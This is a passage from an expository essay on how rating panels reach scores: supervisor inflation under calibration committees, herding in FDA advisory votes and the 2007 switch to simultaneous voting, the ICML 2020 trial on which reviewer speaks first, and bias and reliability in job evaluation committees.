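*The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* found that committees tend to lower ratings from generous supervisors and raise ratings from harsh ones. This makes ratings more consistent and less inflated, but bunches them more closely in the middle. A supervisor who expects this has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the committee moves every rating halfway toward a company average of 5. A supervisor who thinks an employee deserves a 7 would have to submit a 9, because a submitted 7 would become a 6. Supervisors also learn from the committee's adjustments what the company expects, according to the same study, though they could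 use this knowledge to inflate ratings more skilfully.

Supervisors can also bargain with information. Bol, Braga De Aguiar and Lill studied 737 employees and 114 supervisors at one company and found evidence that supervisors are strategic about what they tell the committee. An earlier version of the paper, *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, describes supervisors using meetings about their own employees' ratings to influence the outcome. If a supervisor left out an employee's missed deadline, neither the submitted rating nor the final one would reveal the omission.

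Supervisors sometimes give high ratings for reasons other than bargaining. Many dislike giving bad news. Grabner, Künneke and Moers point out in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (2020) that this reluctance should mainly raise the lowest ratings and so make a supervisor's ratings more alike. A supervisor who wants to look good through their team's results has a reason to raise ratings in general.

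Grabner and colleagues followed 952 supervisors at a professional service firm from 2010 to 2012. Supervisors who showed signs of inflating ratings for their own benefit got lower performance ratings themselves, while supervisors who distinguished more between their employees were more likely to be promoted. The firm may therefore have discouraged exaggeration by punishing it, though the committee could easily mistake a supervisor with an unusually good team for one who exaggerates.

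### When raters represent different interests

Bargaining may be legitimate on some panels. Suppose A represents the department that will pay for a project and C the one that will use it. They may agree on every fact and still want different scores, so averaging their scores cancels no error. They need a settlement that both can accept. A rater who exaggerates a score to reach one is arguably no more dishonest than a seller who asks for more than they expect to get. Trading concessions can also help, because each side can give way on what matters least to it.

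The objection is right that exaggeration isn't necessarily deceptive if everyone expects it. The equilibrium under the mean is also efficient, according to Puppe and Rollmann, so no other score would be better for every rater. But an efficient settlement can still be arbitrary. If the raters' private scores are 2, 3 and 4, the generous rater gets their preferred score on a ten-point scale but has to compromise on a five-point one, although nobody's interests have changed. An honest representative also loses to one who exaggerates, and a trade may harm someone who took no part in it, as happened to A. Applicants and employees often have no representative on the panel.

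Organisations also tend to use the result as a measurement. A funder that supports every application scoring at least 6 assumes that a 6 is a better application than a 5, not that its supporters negotiated better. Most panels probably involve both bargaining and measurement. The union and management members of a job evaluation committee may want different results and also know different things about the job, and people who label training data may have views about how they want a model to behave. Bargaining gives each side a reason to withhold facts that would help the other, so even a settlement that everyone accepts may rest on less information than the raters had between them.

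## Evidence on who scores or speaks first

Anchoring, learning and pressure to agree should give the first rater the most influence, while exaggeration can favour the last. Records of ordinary meetings rarely show which rater has more influence because of the order, since the first to speak is often the most senior or confident member and might have prevailed anyway. The best evidence comes from two cases in which someone outside the group changed the order or visibility of opinions: a new voting rule at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2007 and a randomised trial at a machine learning conference in 2020. Their results seem to conflict.

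### The FDA's new voting rule

The FDA decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It refers difficult applications to advisory committees of outside experts, who usually spend a day hearing and discussing evidence before voting on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve. The votes don't bind the agency, but according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, it follows about 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones.

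Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted one at a time. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes how each member gave their name, voted aloud and passed the microphone on. Members usually explained their votes as they gave them. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chairman called first on a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

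Under the new rule, all members vote at the same time, at first by raising their hands and from 2009 by using voting machines. Each member then states their vote for the record and explains it. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) attributes the change to concern that early votes might influence later ones, perhaps subconsciously, especially if the early votes show a clear trend and a passionate audience is watching. The agency rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public to know each expert's opinion. Dissenting members are therefore still publicly identified, but they no longer know that they are dissenting when they vote.

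Unanimous votes became less common after committees switched from sequential to simultaneous voting. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting and 29% under simultaneous voting. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 1,091 questions about drugs and devices from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, and reports that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. The estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%, after adjusting for the kind of product, the make-up of the committee and the wording of the question.

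Small changes in how individuals vote produce larger changes in how often a committee is unanimous. Suppose a committee has eleven members, the standard number, and each independently has a 93% chance of voting yes. They will all vote yes 45% of the time. If each member's chance drops to 90%, that falls to 31%. In Newham and Midjord's data, the average share of members who voted with the majority fell only from 87% to 84%. Committees were still unanimous on more than a quarter of questions when nobody could see anyone else's vote, so unanimity isn't proof of herding.

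### Estimating the number of herd votes

Newham and Midjord tried to work out how many members had voted against their own opinion. They first compared each member's vote with the previous member's. The two matched about 6 percentage points more often under sequential voting than under simultaneous voting, after adjusting for differences between questions and members. They regard this as consistent with herding but inconclusive, so they also built a statistical model of how members decide.

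In the model, the correct answer to each question is either yes or no. Each member forms a private impression, represented by a number that is usually above 0.5 if the answer is yes and below 0.5 if it is no. Members vote yes if they think the probability that yes is correct exceeds some standard of proof. Some members rely only on their own impression, and the rest, called herd types, also consider the votes they have heard.

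Let μ be the probability that yes is correct before a member considers their own impression, π the standard of proof and τ a measure of how precise the impressions are. The member votes yes if their impression is above

1/2 + (π − μ) / (2τ(μ + π − 2μπ)).

Newham and Midjord estimate that members are slightly cautious (π = 0.58) and that an impression is misleading 20% of the time (τ = 1.26).

Suppose yes and no start out equally likely. The first voter needs an impression above 0.56 to vote yes. If they vote yes, the probability that yes is correct rises to 84%, and a herd type voting second needs an impression of only about 0.27. A second voter of this type with an impression of 0.4 would have voted no if voting alone but now votes yes, which is a herd vote. The first vote would have made no difference if their impression had been 0.7 or 0.2.

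In the model, an estimated 48% of members are herd types. The estimate rises to 52% if herd types are assumed to treat every earlier vote as the voter's own assessment, ignoring that those voters may have been following others too. About half of the members are therefore willing to vote against their private assessment, but most of the time they have no reason to. Newham and Midjord simulated the same members voting under both rules, and about 9% of the sequential votes were herd votes. That is roughly one vote per question on a committee of eleven, and a little under a fifth of the votes cast by herd types.

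The 9% figure comes from simulating the fitted model, so nobody can identify the actual votes behind it. It ranged from 6.7% to 9.8%, depending on how herd types interpret earlier votes and how likely yes seemed at the start. Even this modest amount of herding made unanimity much more common. When the initial probability of yes was 80%, the simulated committees were unanimous 42.6% of the time under sequential voting and 28.5% under simultaneous voting, both close to the real figures.

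Among temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for particular meetings, 55% were herd types, compared with 38% of regular members. Regular members had the most accurate impressions on average, so temporary members had some reason to defer. According to Newham and Midjord, herds rarely form around the wrong answer, but they do so often enough that simultaneous voting combines members' knowledge better than sequential voting. The advantage is greatest when members are poorly informed.

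One weakness of the model is that herd types learn only from other members' votes, whereas real members also heard reasons. Suppose C means to vote yes, but A votes no and points out that the trial excluded older patients. If C had overlooked this and now votes no, the model can count C's vote as herding, so the 9% may include some ordinary persuasion. The model's estimates of how well informed members are also rely partly on simultaneous votes, and could be wrong if the new rule came with better discussions.

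### Whether the discussions changed instead

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* argues that the discussions did improve, and that this explains most of the fall in unanimity. Under sequential voting, most members could expect to hear some colleagues' conclusions before voting, so they had less reason to draw out those colleagues' views during the discussion. Under simultaneous voting, a member who stays passive in the discussion has to vote without knowing what the others think, so members should ask more questions, raise more considerations and find more to disagree about.

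To measure how varied each discussion was, the researchers used software that places words in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. The more subjects a meeting covers, the more widely its words are spread. After the change, the variance of the words' positions was about 3.3% larger per dimension on average. Members also addressed more of their questions to each other, with the share of questions in a meeting that named another voting member rising from 8.0% to 9.9%. Speaking time became more equal, and members' language became more positive and differed less in how much confidence and status it projected.

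Meetings with more varied discussion were less likely to end in a unanimous vote. When the researchers accounted for this, the remaining effect of the new voting rule was no longer statistically significant. They attribute 52.5% of the fall in unanimity to the change in discussion, and conclude that herding is at best an incomplete explanation.

This doesn't show that herding was unimportant. Measured in log-odds, the total effect of the new rule was −0.53, and the part that discussion did not explain was −0.25. The 95% confidence interval for that part runs from about −0.70 to 0.20, so it includes both no effect and an effect larger than the estimated total. The researchers also could not assign variety of discussion at random. A drug with several worrying side effects gives members more to talk about and more reason to split, and members who already disagree may cover more topics as they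 argue. Either would produce a link between varied discussion and divided votes, even if the discussion changed nobody's mind.

If herding was the main problem, simultaneous scoring would help even a panel that never discusses anything, but such a panel would gain little if the benefit came through discussion.

### What else changed in 2007

All the committees switched at about the same time, so researchers can only compare the years before with the years after. Several other things also changed around 2007, and any of them could be responsible for part of the difference.

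The guidance that recommends simultaneous voting also says chairs should generate a robust discussion before each vote and seek every member's views, and it calls for clearer questions and fuller briefing materials. These instructions could have made discussions more varied even if members had kept voting in turn. This is probably the biggest problem for the incentive explanation, because no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of recommendations that reached every committee together.

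Simultaneous voting also separated the vote from its explanation. Under the old rule, a member could attach conditions to a yes vote, and the FDA worried that such comments might change the meaning of the question for later voters. Suppose A votes yes on the understanding that only severely ill patients will take the drug. B and C may then vote yes to this narrower proposal, though they would have voted no to the original. The vote would count as unanimous, and none of the three would have gone against their own opinion. Under the new rule, B and C have to answer the question as written.

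Urfalino and Costa report that critics had accused the FDA of being too accommodating to drug companies, especially after Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and that a newspaper investigation found that 10 of the 32 members of one committee had financial ties to the industry. Around the time of the voting reform, the agency also made it harder for experts with such ties to take part. Committees may have become more willing to criticise applications for these reasons, even without the voting reform.

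*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* addresses some of these concerns. Its results held when the researchers adjusted for conflicts of interest, compared meetings with the same chair, and looked only at the three years on either side of the change. They also held when the researchers excluded meetings in which members raised their hands and could still glance at each other. The narrower period makes a slow drift in attitudes a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the rest of the guidance.

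### Whether the recommendations improved

A committee that is less often unanimous is not necessarily more accurate. To test accuracy, the researchers followed 215 drugs that the FDA had approved after a committee recommended them. They looked for drugs that later left the market because of safety or effectiveness problems, and for boxed warnings, the most serious warnings the FDA requires on a drug's label.

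| Event after approval | Drugs evaluated before the change | Drugs evaluated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so they did not achieve this by turning more drugs down.

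Drugs from the earlier period had been on the market longer, so there had been more time for problems to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The rate of these warnings fell by an estimated 94%, which is hard to take at face value because it is based on 20 warnings in total and a model with many other variables. The estimate for stronger warnings pointed toward an increase but was far too imprecise to mean much.

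The drugs' labels suggest another possible explanation. Before the change, 27 of the 70 approved drugs (39%) carried a boxed warning from the start, compared with 77 of 145 (53%) afterwards. A drug that starts with a boxed warning can't receive its first one later. The committees may have been spotting risks earlier, as the researchers believe. But the FDA decides what goes on the label, and after the Vioxx controversy it may have become quicker to require warnings, whatever its committees said.

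The comparison also misses cases in which a committee wrongly recommended against a good drug, because such a drug would rarely reach the market and its performance there would remain unknown. Simultaneous voting may well have improved the committees' advice, but these figures are much weaker evidence of that than of the fall in unanimity.

### Members who speak later

The fall in unanimity indicates that the procedure matters, but not that the first voter has more influence than the tenth. A committee could also become more unanimous if everyone were drawn toward a majority that formed halfway through. Detecting a rater-order effect requires comparing members who speak early with those who speak late.

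*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* compares members who spoke earlier and later on one FDA committee, the panel on devices for the heart and circulation. It covers meetings from 1997 to 2005 in which the panel split over whether to approve a product. Seating determined the order in which members spoke and voted, and those who spoke later were significantly more likely to end up in the minority.

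Members who speak early could be in the majority more often because they helped to create it. An early speaker who disagrees with most of the panel has time to win people over, and may no longer be in the minority when the panel votes. A late speaker with the same opinion speaks after the others have largely made up their minds. The pattern could therefore be consistent with herding, although herding should also put later members in the majority.

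The pattern also appeared in meetings where members voted simultaneously, so hearing earlier votes can't be its only cause. This suggests that speaking order during the discussion, which the 2007 reform didn't change, also matters. However, the evidence from simultaneous meetings was weaker, with a p-value of 0.045 compared with 0.0058 for sequential ones.

The study excludes unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete. The seating was also not random. If the panel tended to place occasional members or those with unusual expertise toward the end, those members might have dissented wherever they sat. In the drug committees, Newham and Midjord found no relation between voting order and members' education or whether they were regular members. They also found no clear tendency for members in later seats to side with the majority of votes already cast. Their data therefore neither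 confirm the pattern nor rule it out on the device panel.

### A randomised trial of who speaks first

Stelmakh and colleagues asked particular reviewers to open the discussions of papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which reviewed papers online. Typically, three or four reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 and wrote a review before they could see anyone else's. The authors then replied, and the reviewers read the reply and one another's reviews before discussing the paper. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a group of papers, managed the discussion and helped make the final decision.

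The trial used 1,544 borderline papers, each with at least one reviewer leaning toward acceptance and one toward rejection. For 755 papers, chosen at random, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative reviewer to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Without the second request, more positive reviewers might have taken part in the first group and more negative reviewers in the second, so any difference between the groups could have come from who took part rather than who went first. Reviewers and area chairs did not know about the experiment.

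| | Most positive reviewer asked to open | Most negative reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Average initial score of the reviewer who opened | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in that reviewer's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in the average of all reviewers' scores | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the standard deviation of the scores | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

Papers did slightly worse when the first speaker was positive, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122; 95% confidence interval from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher). If the first speaker had swayed the others, these papers should have done better.

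Not every reviewer did as asked. The most positive reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second, a difference of 44 percentage points. Dividing the effect of the requests by 0.44 roughly corrects for this. After the correction, even at the upper end of the confidence interval, having the most positive reviewer open instead of the most negative would raise a paper's chance of acceptance by only about 2 percentage points. The largest plausible effect on the average score would be about 0.1 points on the six-point scale. The trial did not find an effect, and these results make a large one unlikely.

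Reviewers influenced one another, or at least their scores moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling by about a fifth in both groups. Reviewers who spoke first moved roughly a fifth to a quarter of the way toward the average initial score for papers in the trial, much like the reviewers who saw invented scores in the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues. The scores converged on the average of the initial scores, and who spoke first made no detectable difference.

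### Why the first speaker had no advantage

The most likely explanation is that the reviewers had already scored the papers independently and could read each other's scores. In the running example, if A had opened by defending the 4, the others might have heard a new argument, but they wouldn't have learned a new score. They also couldn't have counted A's opinion twice, as later raters can in sequential scoring.

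Having already written down a score may also have made reviewers less willing to change it. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that reviewers could have been anchored to their initial opinions, or that careful analytical work makes people less prone to such biases. The trial did not test any of these explanations, because every reviewer scored before the discussion. Testing them would have required another group of papers that reviewers discussed before scoring.

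The result is also limited because the researchers compared only the most positive and most negative reviewers. A reviewer with a moderate opinion might have had a different effect by speaking first. The area chairs and program chairs who made the decisions could also read every review themselves, so they had less need to rely on the tone of the discussion than a panel that must agree on a score before the meeting ends.

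### Earlier experiments on first proposals

The trial's result is surprising given older laboratory research on what psychologists call first advocacy. Stelmakh and colleagues review three such experiments. In one, McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) found that the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the combined opinions members had given privately beforehand. In another, Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991) found that the effect depended partly on the proposer's status.

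In both experiments, members decided for themselves who would go first. Someone who volunteers is probably more assertive than average and might have dominated the group from any position. The first proposal can also predict the decision without causing it. If a member listens for ten minutes, senses that most people favour a 5 and then proposes a 5, the group will probably agree, but it might have settled on a 5 anyway.

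Weisband (1992) found some support for this second possibility. The first person to propose a decision had influence when they spoke after a general discussion, once they had some idea of what the others thought. When Weisband chose the first proposer at random, that person had much less influence. However, everyone in those groups knew the choice was random, so they may not have treated the first proposer as a leader. At ICML, the other reviewers could not tell that someone had asked the opener to begin, and the opener still had no detectable advantage.

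### Convergence without a first speaker

Scores can move together even if nobody goes first. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an analysis by Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) of reviews at a large conference on language processing, where reviewers also tended to move toward the average of the initial scores after the authors replied. Records like these don't establish the cause, because by the time reviewers revise, they have usually read the authors' reply as well as their colleagues' scores and arguments. A good reply to the harshest reviewer's objection would raise the lowest score and bring it closer to the average, even if that reviewer ignored the other scores.

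Roumbanis (2017), in *Academic judgments under uncertainty*, studied convergence by observing ten panels at the Swedish Research Council. He concluded that they showed collective anchoring, which he attributed to grading scales, average rankings, and members' efforts to reach consensus when they disagreed or were unsure. An average ranking doesn't come from any single speaker, so it could pull a panel toward a result regardless of speaking order. Observation can show how members used the grades and rankings, which a table of scores can't, but it can't show what the same panels would have decided without them.

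### What separates the two settings

The FDA's committees and the ICML reviewers differed in ways that could explain the different results. Under the old FDA rule, members had not recorded an independent opinion before the voting began, so an early vote was often the clearest sign of what a colleague thought. They also voted yes or no, which didn't show how close each member's decision was. ICML reviewers had already scored papers on a six-point scale and explained their scores in writing.

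The FDA research mainly shows what happened when members could no longer see earlier votes, whereas the ICML trial left the scores visible and changed only who spoke first. The results are compatible if a colleague's opinion influences raters mainly when they learn it before forming or recording their own. The other FDA members could see the first vote before casting their own, but the ICML reviewers had scored the papers before anyone spoke.

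Having raters score independently before discussion may therefore remove the first speaker's advantage without stopping scores from converging. Scores also converged in the grant panels studied by Pier and colleagues, where reviewers had submitted preliminary scores too.

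## Job evaluation committees

Many organisations use a committee to decide where each job belongs on their pay scale. Committee members often score alone before they talk, as the reviewers in the ICML trial did. Unlike those reviewers, they usually have to agree on one score, and the result can change what people earn.

Job evaluation ranks jobs by the demands they place on workers. The committee scores the job, not the person, so an excellent accountant and a mediocre one in the same post get the same score. The ranking doesn't set pay by itself. According to East Dunbartonshire Council's *Job evaluation*, an older guide that draws on the experience of the British conciliation service Acas, employers normally negotiate pay separately with employees or their unions.

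### How points become a pay grade

A common method is points rating, also called the point-factor method. It breaks each job into factors such as skill, responsibility and effort, and often splits these into subfactors. Each subfactor has levels with written descriptions, each worth a fixed number of points. The points add up to a total for the job, and jobs with similar totals go into the same pay grade.

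Some factors can earn more points than others, which gives them more weight in the total. NHS Employers' *Job evaluation weighting and scoring* sets out the weights for Britain's National Health Service, where a job can score at most 1,000 points:

| Group of factors | Number of factors | Maximum points for each | Maximum points for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 60 | 360 |
| Freedom to act | 1 | 60 | 60 |
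| Knowledge | 1 | 240 | 240 |
| Skills | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| Effort and environment | 4 | 25 | 100 |

The designers of the NHS job evaluation scheme gave knowledge the largest weight because they saw the NHS as a knowledge-based organisation. They also made the steps between levels larger toward the top of each factor, so a one-level disagreement changes the score more for a demanding job than for a simple one.

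When the designers tried other weights, the rank order of the jobs hardly changed, as one would expect if jobs that score highly on one factor tend to score highly on the others. But a job can keep its rank and still move into a different grade.

### Scoring alone, then agreeing

The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, publishes a procedure for evaluating jobs without undervaluing the work that women usually do. In the catering and events company that EIGE's *Preparing for the job evaluation and classification* uses as an example, the committee first holds a half-day workshop to agree on what each level means. For communication skills, members decide that level 3 covers regular contact with colleagues and occasional contact with outsiders, as when a waiter takes orders and passes them to the kitchen. Level 4 covers complex negotiation or conflict resolution, as when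 an event coordinator deals with clients' complaints.

Members then work alone. EIGE's *Step 2. Score each job profile* tells them to compare one job at a time with the description of each level, choose a level from 0 to 5 for every subfactor, and briefly note their reasons. Afterwards they meet and discuss the levels until they reach consensus. They enter the agreed levels into a spreadsheet, which calculates the job's total.

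At the example company, the chair collected everyone's scores, and the committee spent two half-day sessions on the subfactors where members disagreed. EIGE's *Conducting a job evaluation and classification* describes a debate about whether a kitchen porter's physical effort was level 3 or 4. The porter frequently lifted loads of up to 20 kg and worked shifts of 8 to 10 hours, so the committee agreed on level 4.

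Members who first chose level 3 may have given in rather than learned something, since they had presumably read about the lifting and the shifts before they scored. Their notes could help show which happened. If a member's notes mention the heavy lifting and still give level 3, that member probably learned nothing new from the discussion.

The committee also couldn't settle on a midpoint between levels 3 and 4, because the scale has only whole levels, so someone had to move a full level. On a scale like this, members who want to compromise have to trade across subfactors, for example by accepting level 4 for physical effort in return for a lower level on something else. Each agreed level might then look reasonable, even though the members chose the levels partly by trading.

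The individual scores are less independent than they appear. When the committee used a waiter and an event coordinator to define the levels, it largely decided those jobs' communication scores before anyone scored alone. The workshop is probably still worthwhile, because without it, members who read the scale differently would disagree for reasons unrelated to the jobs. But whoever suggested the examples may have influenced many later scores.

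A committee that discusses only disagreements saves time but misses mistakes that all its members share. EIGE warns committees against treating care or communication as a personal quality instead of a demand of the job. If every member makes that mistake and gives a care job a 2, the committee won't discuss the score because no one disagrees.

### How one level can change a pay grade

Suppose each level of physical effort is worth 20 points and the boundary between two pay grades is at 400. A porter's job has 330 points from its other subfactors, so it totals 390 if the committee gives physical effort level 3, and 410 if the committee gives it level 4.

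A and B think level 3 is right, and C thinks level 4 is. The mean of their scores would give a total of about 397 and the median 390, so the job would stay in the lower grade either way. If the committee has to agree and A and B give way, the total is 410 and every porter moves up a grade. If the higher grade pays €2,000 more a year and the employer has 30 porters, the concession costs €60,000 a year.

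Most concessions would not have this effect. If grades are 80 points wide and the jobs' totals are spread evenly, a 20-point change moves a quarter of jobs across a boundary. But committees score each job on many subfactors, and several concessions in the same direction add up. Four 20-point increases would raise any job by a full grade.

A member who knows the running total can work out which concessions matter. C may see that the job stands at 390 and argue for an extra level on whichever subfactor the others seem least sure about. A manager worried about the wage bill may resist a level that they privately think is right. Both are scoring strategically, but they are aiming for a grade rather than the highest or lowest possible total, so C gains nothing by pushing the job from 410 to 430.

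If committee members often adjust scores to push jobs over a grade boundary, an unusual number of totals should fall just above it and few just below. This pattern is evidence of such scoring only if the employer fixed the boundaries beforehand, since some employers place boundaries in gaps between existing totals.

The company in EIGE's example entered its scores into the spreadsheet only after the committee had agreed on every job, which would have made it harder for members to aim for a particular grade during the discussion. But anyone who knew the points for each level could have added them up by hand, and a committee that dislikes the final grades may be tempted to reopen the scores.

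### How closely individual evaluators agree

Madigan (1982), in *Job Evaluation as a Determinant of Job Worth*, had four raters evaluate 20 jobs at an organisation that provided information and training. One of the plans they used was developed locally and had ten factors and a maximum of 1,000 points. The correlations between different raters' totals ranged from 0.93 to 0.98. For the separate factors, the average correlation was between 0.75 and 0.95, and some pairs of raters had correlations as low as 0.58.

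Raters often put the same job in different pay grades, even though their totals were highly correlated. When Madigan converted the totals into 12 grades, two raters agreed on the grade in 61 of 120 comparisons, were one grade apart in 45, and were at least two grades apart in 14.

The correlations are high because the jobs were so different. Any sensible rater will give a director far more points than a typist, and agreement about such large differences is enough to produce a high correlation. Pay grades depend on much smaller differences. The typical error in one rater's total, known as the standard error of measurement, is

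SD × √(1 − r),

where SD is the standard deviation of the jobs' totals and r is the reliability of the scores. In Madigan's data the SD was about 188 points. Even with a reliability of 0.95, the typical error is 42 points, and most of the grades were only 70 points wide.

A job whose true total is in the middle of such a grade is 35 points from either edge. If errors follow a normal distribution, one rater will put it in the wrong grade about 40% of the time. The mean of four raters with independent errors would have a typical error of 21 points and would put the job in the wrong grade about 10% of the time.

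Madigan offers one explanation for why raters agreed more about totals than about factors. Raters already have an idea of how the jobs should rank, and when a total doesn't fit, they change some of the factor scores until it does. Madigan's conversations with the three raters who worked for the organisation partly confirmed this. Raters adjusted their scores less than they might have because the study didn't affect anyone's pay.

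The correlations alone would not establish that raters adjust their scores. A total adds up ten judgements whose errors partly cancel out, so totals should be more reliable than single factors even if nobody adjusts anything. The conversations are better evidence that raters adjust. If adjustment is common, a points plan may do little more than put numbers on a ranking raters already had in mind.

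### Anchors that all the members share

An employee's idea of how jobs should rank probably depends heavily on what those jobs pay. In *The effects of group process on reducing bias in job evaluation*, Lengnick-Hall varied the salary information that people saw when they evaluated jobs. The points they assigned followed current salary regardless of the jobs' content. More explicit instructions about which information was relevant reduced the effect.

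Lengnick-Hall then tested whether groups would correct the bias. Some groups had a leader and decided by majority vote, while others had no leader and needed unanimous agreement. The two kinds of group worked differently, but neither reduced the bias. *The Effects of Group Process on Bias in Job Evaluation* (Lengnick-Hall, 1989) reports the same result, quite possibly from the same experiment, and credits Grams and Schwab (1985) with demonstrating salary bias earlier.

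Groups cannot easily correct an error that all their members share. Suppose a high salary adds half a level to every member's score on each of ten subfactors, and a level is worth 20 points. The job then gets 100 points too many, which is more than a full grade in the invented example. A committee of thirty would make the same error as a committee of three, even if its members scored alone. The employer could leave pay out of the committee's papers, but members often know roughly what their colleagues earn.

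Employers usually pay more for harder jobs, so a rater who knew nothing else about a job could reasonably start from its salary. But one purpose of job evaluation is to find jobs whose pay is wrong. If an employer has underpaid a job that mostly women do, a committee that treats the salary as evidence of the job's demands will tend to confirm the underpayment.

Benchmark jobs are familiar jobs chosen deliberately from across the organisation to serve as anchors. The committee evaluates them first and then uses them as reference points. Madigan's raters also used a commercial plan with three broad factors, but had no benchmark jobs to help them interpret its vague levels. They were confused until they had scored and discussed some jobs. The correlations between their totals ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, lower than under the local plan. Madigan considered benchmarks essential for a plan like this,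 though the broad factors themselves may have caused some of the disagreement.

Benchmarks make raters more consistent, but they also spread any error in the first few scores. If a committee overrates the first job it discusses, it may overrate every job it later compares with that one. A member who wins the early arguments could therefore affect the scores of jobs they say nothing about.

A chair or outside consultant who states a score first can also anchor members' scores. In EIGE's example, the chair avoids this at the start by collecting scores that members have already chosen. The chair may still open discussion of a disputed level by saying which level seems right. Members may then use the chair's choice as a starting point, assume the chair knows best, or avoid contradicting someone senior.

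The evidence on seniority comes from related settings. *Do consensus meetings undermine the validity of assessment centres?* analyses a transcript of a meeting in which assessors compared their views of job candidates. Some assessors tried to persuade the others to appoint particular people, and some used their seniority to do it. One transcript can't show how common this is or whether it changed the decision. In *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, Morgeson and Campion (1997) propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that lower-ranking members of job analysis committees will conform more.

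### Whether the committee needs to meet

If members have already scored every job alone, the organisation could average their scores instead of meeting to agree on them. Heetderks, Baughn and Tetrick asked about "the need for committee meetings" in the title of a 1989 conference paper that compared consensus ratings with pooled individual ratings.

In *The consensus judgment process in job evaluation* (Durr, 1985), 160 college students scored jobs individually with a points method, then agreed on scores in groups of four, each with a chairperson. The average of the members' individual scores accurately predicted the group's score, so meeting changed the score little compared with simply averaging.

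There are two reasons for caution. Madigan's results show that high agreement across jobs can hide differences big enough to change a grade, and an accurate prediction could hide them too. The students also had less to tell each other than real committee members would. A nurse on a hospital's committee may know that ward clerks spend half their time calming relatives, even if the job description leaves this out. The other members wouldn't learn this if the committee only averaged their scores.

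*Are Consensus Ratings of Functional Job Analysis Scales More Reliable* (Chung-Yan, Schat and Cronshaw, 2019) tested whether discussion improves the ratings of trained analysts. Six analysts independently rated 50 written task descriptions on ten scales, such as how complex the task was and how much reasoning it required. The researchers then returned the ratings, randomly paired the analysts and asked each pair to agree on one set. The average reliability was 0.75 for a single analyst and 0.78 for a single pair, a difference that was not statistically significant.

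The result is less favourable to discussion than it first appears, because each pair had two people's judgements to draw on. A standard formula gives the expected reliability of the average of n independent raters:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the reliability of one rater. With two raters and a reliability of 0.75, this is 1.5 / 1.75, or about 0.86. The pairs' 0.78 corresponds to only about 1.2 independent raters. Simply averaging the two analysts' ratings would probably have been more reliable than having them talk.

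One possible reason is that the pairs settled many disagreements by adopting one analyst's rating, which would lose the benefit of averaging. Rounding may also have contributed, since an average can fall between two levels and an agreed rating on most of these scales could not. The calculation isn't a direct test, and there were only three pairs. The analysts were also rating separate tasks, not giving whole jobs points that would affect pay.

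The method a committee uses to reach a group score may also affect that score. Hornsby et al. (1994), in *The Impact of Decision-Making Methodology on Job Evaluation Outcomes*, used the US civil service's nine-factor plan to compare three methods. Traditional open discussion produced higher scores than members had given initially. The nominal group technique, in which members usually write down their views and present them in turn before discussing them, produced lower scores. The Delphi technique, in which members usually revise their written answers after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's, left the scores unchanged.

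Morgeson and Campion convert two of these results into salaries. At $10 a point, the job would pay $29,540 a year after open discussion and $28,600 after Delphi, a difference of $940 for each person in the job. They attribute the increase to group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to push opinions further in the direction members already favoured. But members might instead have reminded each other of overlooked duties, which could make the higher score more accurate. Comparing group scores with initial scores can't show which explanation is right.

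Polarisation may also affect panels that assess people. Morgeson and Campion describe research by Sackett and Wilson (1982) on assessment centres, where several assessors rate job candidates. When three assessors gave a candidate 5 on a five-point scale, the group adopted that score 81% of the time, compared with 61% when three assessors gave a 3. Assessors may find extreme scores more persuasive, or they may find it easier to agree about candidates who earn three top marks.

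Hornsby et al. come closest to testing whether visible scores influence job evaluation, but the three techniques they compared differed in several ways. One of them, Delphi, usually lets members see the group's scores, so it isn't a hidden-score condition. An unchanged average also wouldn't rule out influence, because individual scores can move closer together without changing it. No experiment appears to have varied only whether job evaluation committee members can see each other's scores.

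The claim that early scores pull later ones toward them in these committees is therefore an inference from other panels. The grant reviewers studied by Pier and colleagues are perhaps the most similar, because they had relevant expertise and scored alone before a discussion. Their scores then converged within each panel but not between panels. If job evaluation committees behave the same way, two committees at one employer could each be unanimous and still put the same job in different grades.

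Committees that affect pay might also behave differently from grant panels. Morgeson and Campion predict less conformity when the purpose is to set pay, because members care about the outcome and will resist the group. They expect scores to drift upward instead. This fits the higher scores that Hornsby et al. found after open discussion, though it needs a test with real committees.

### Joint committees and acceptance

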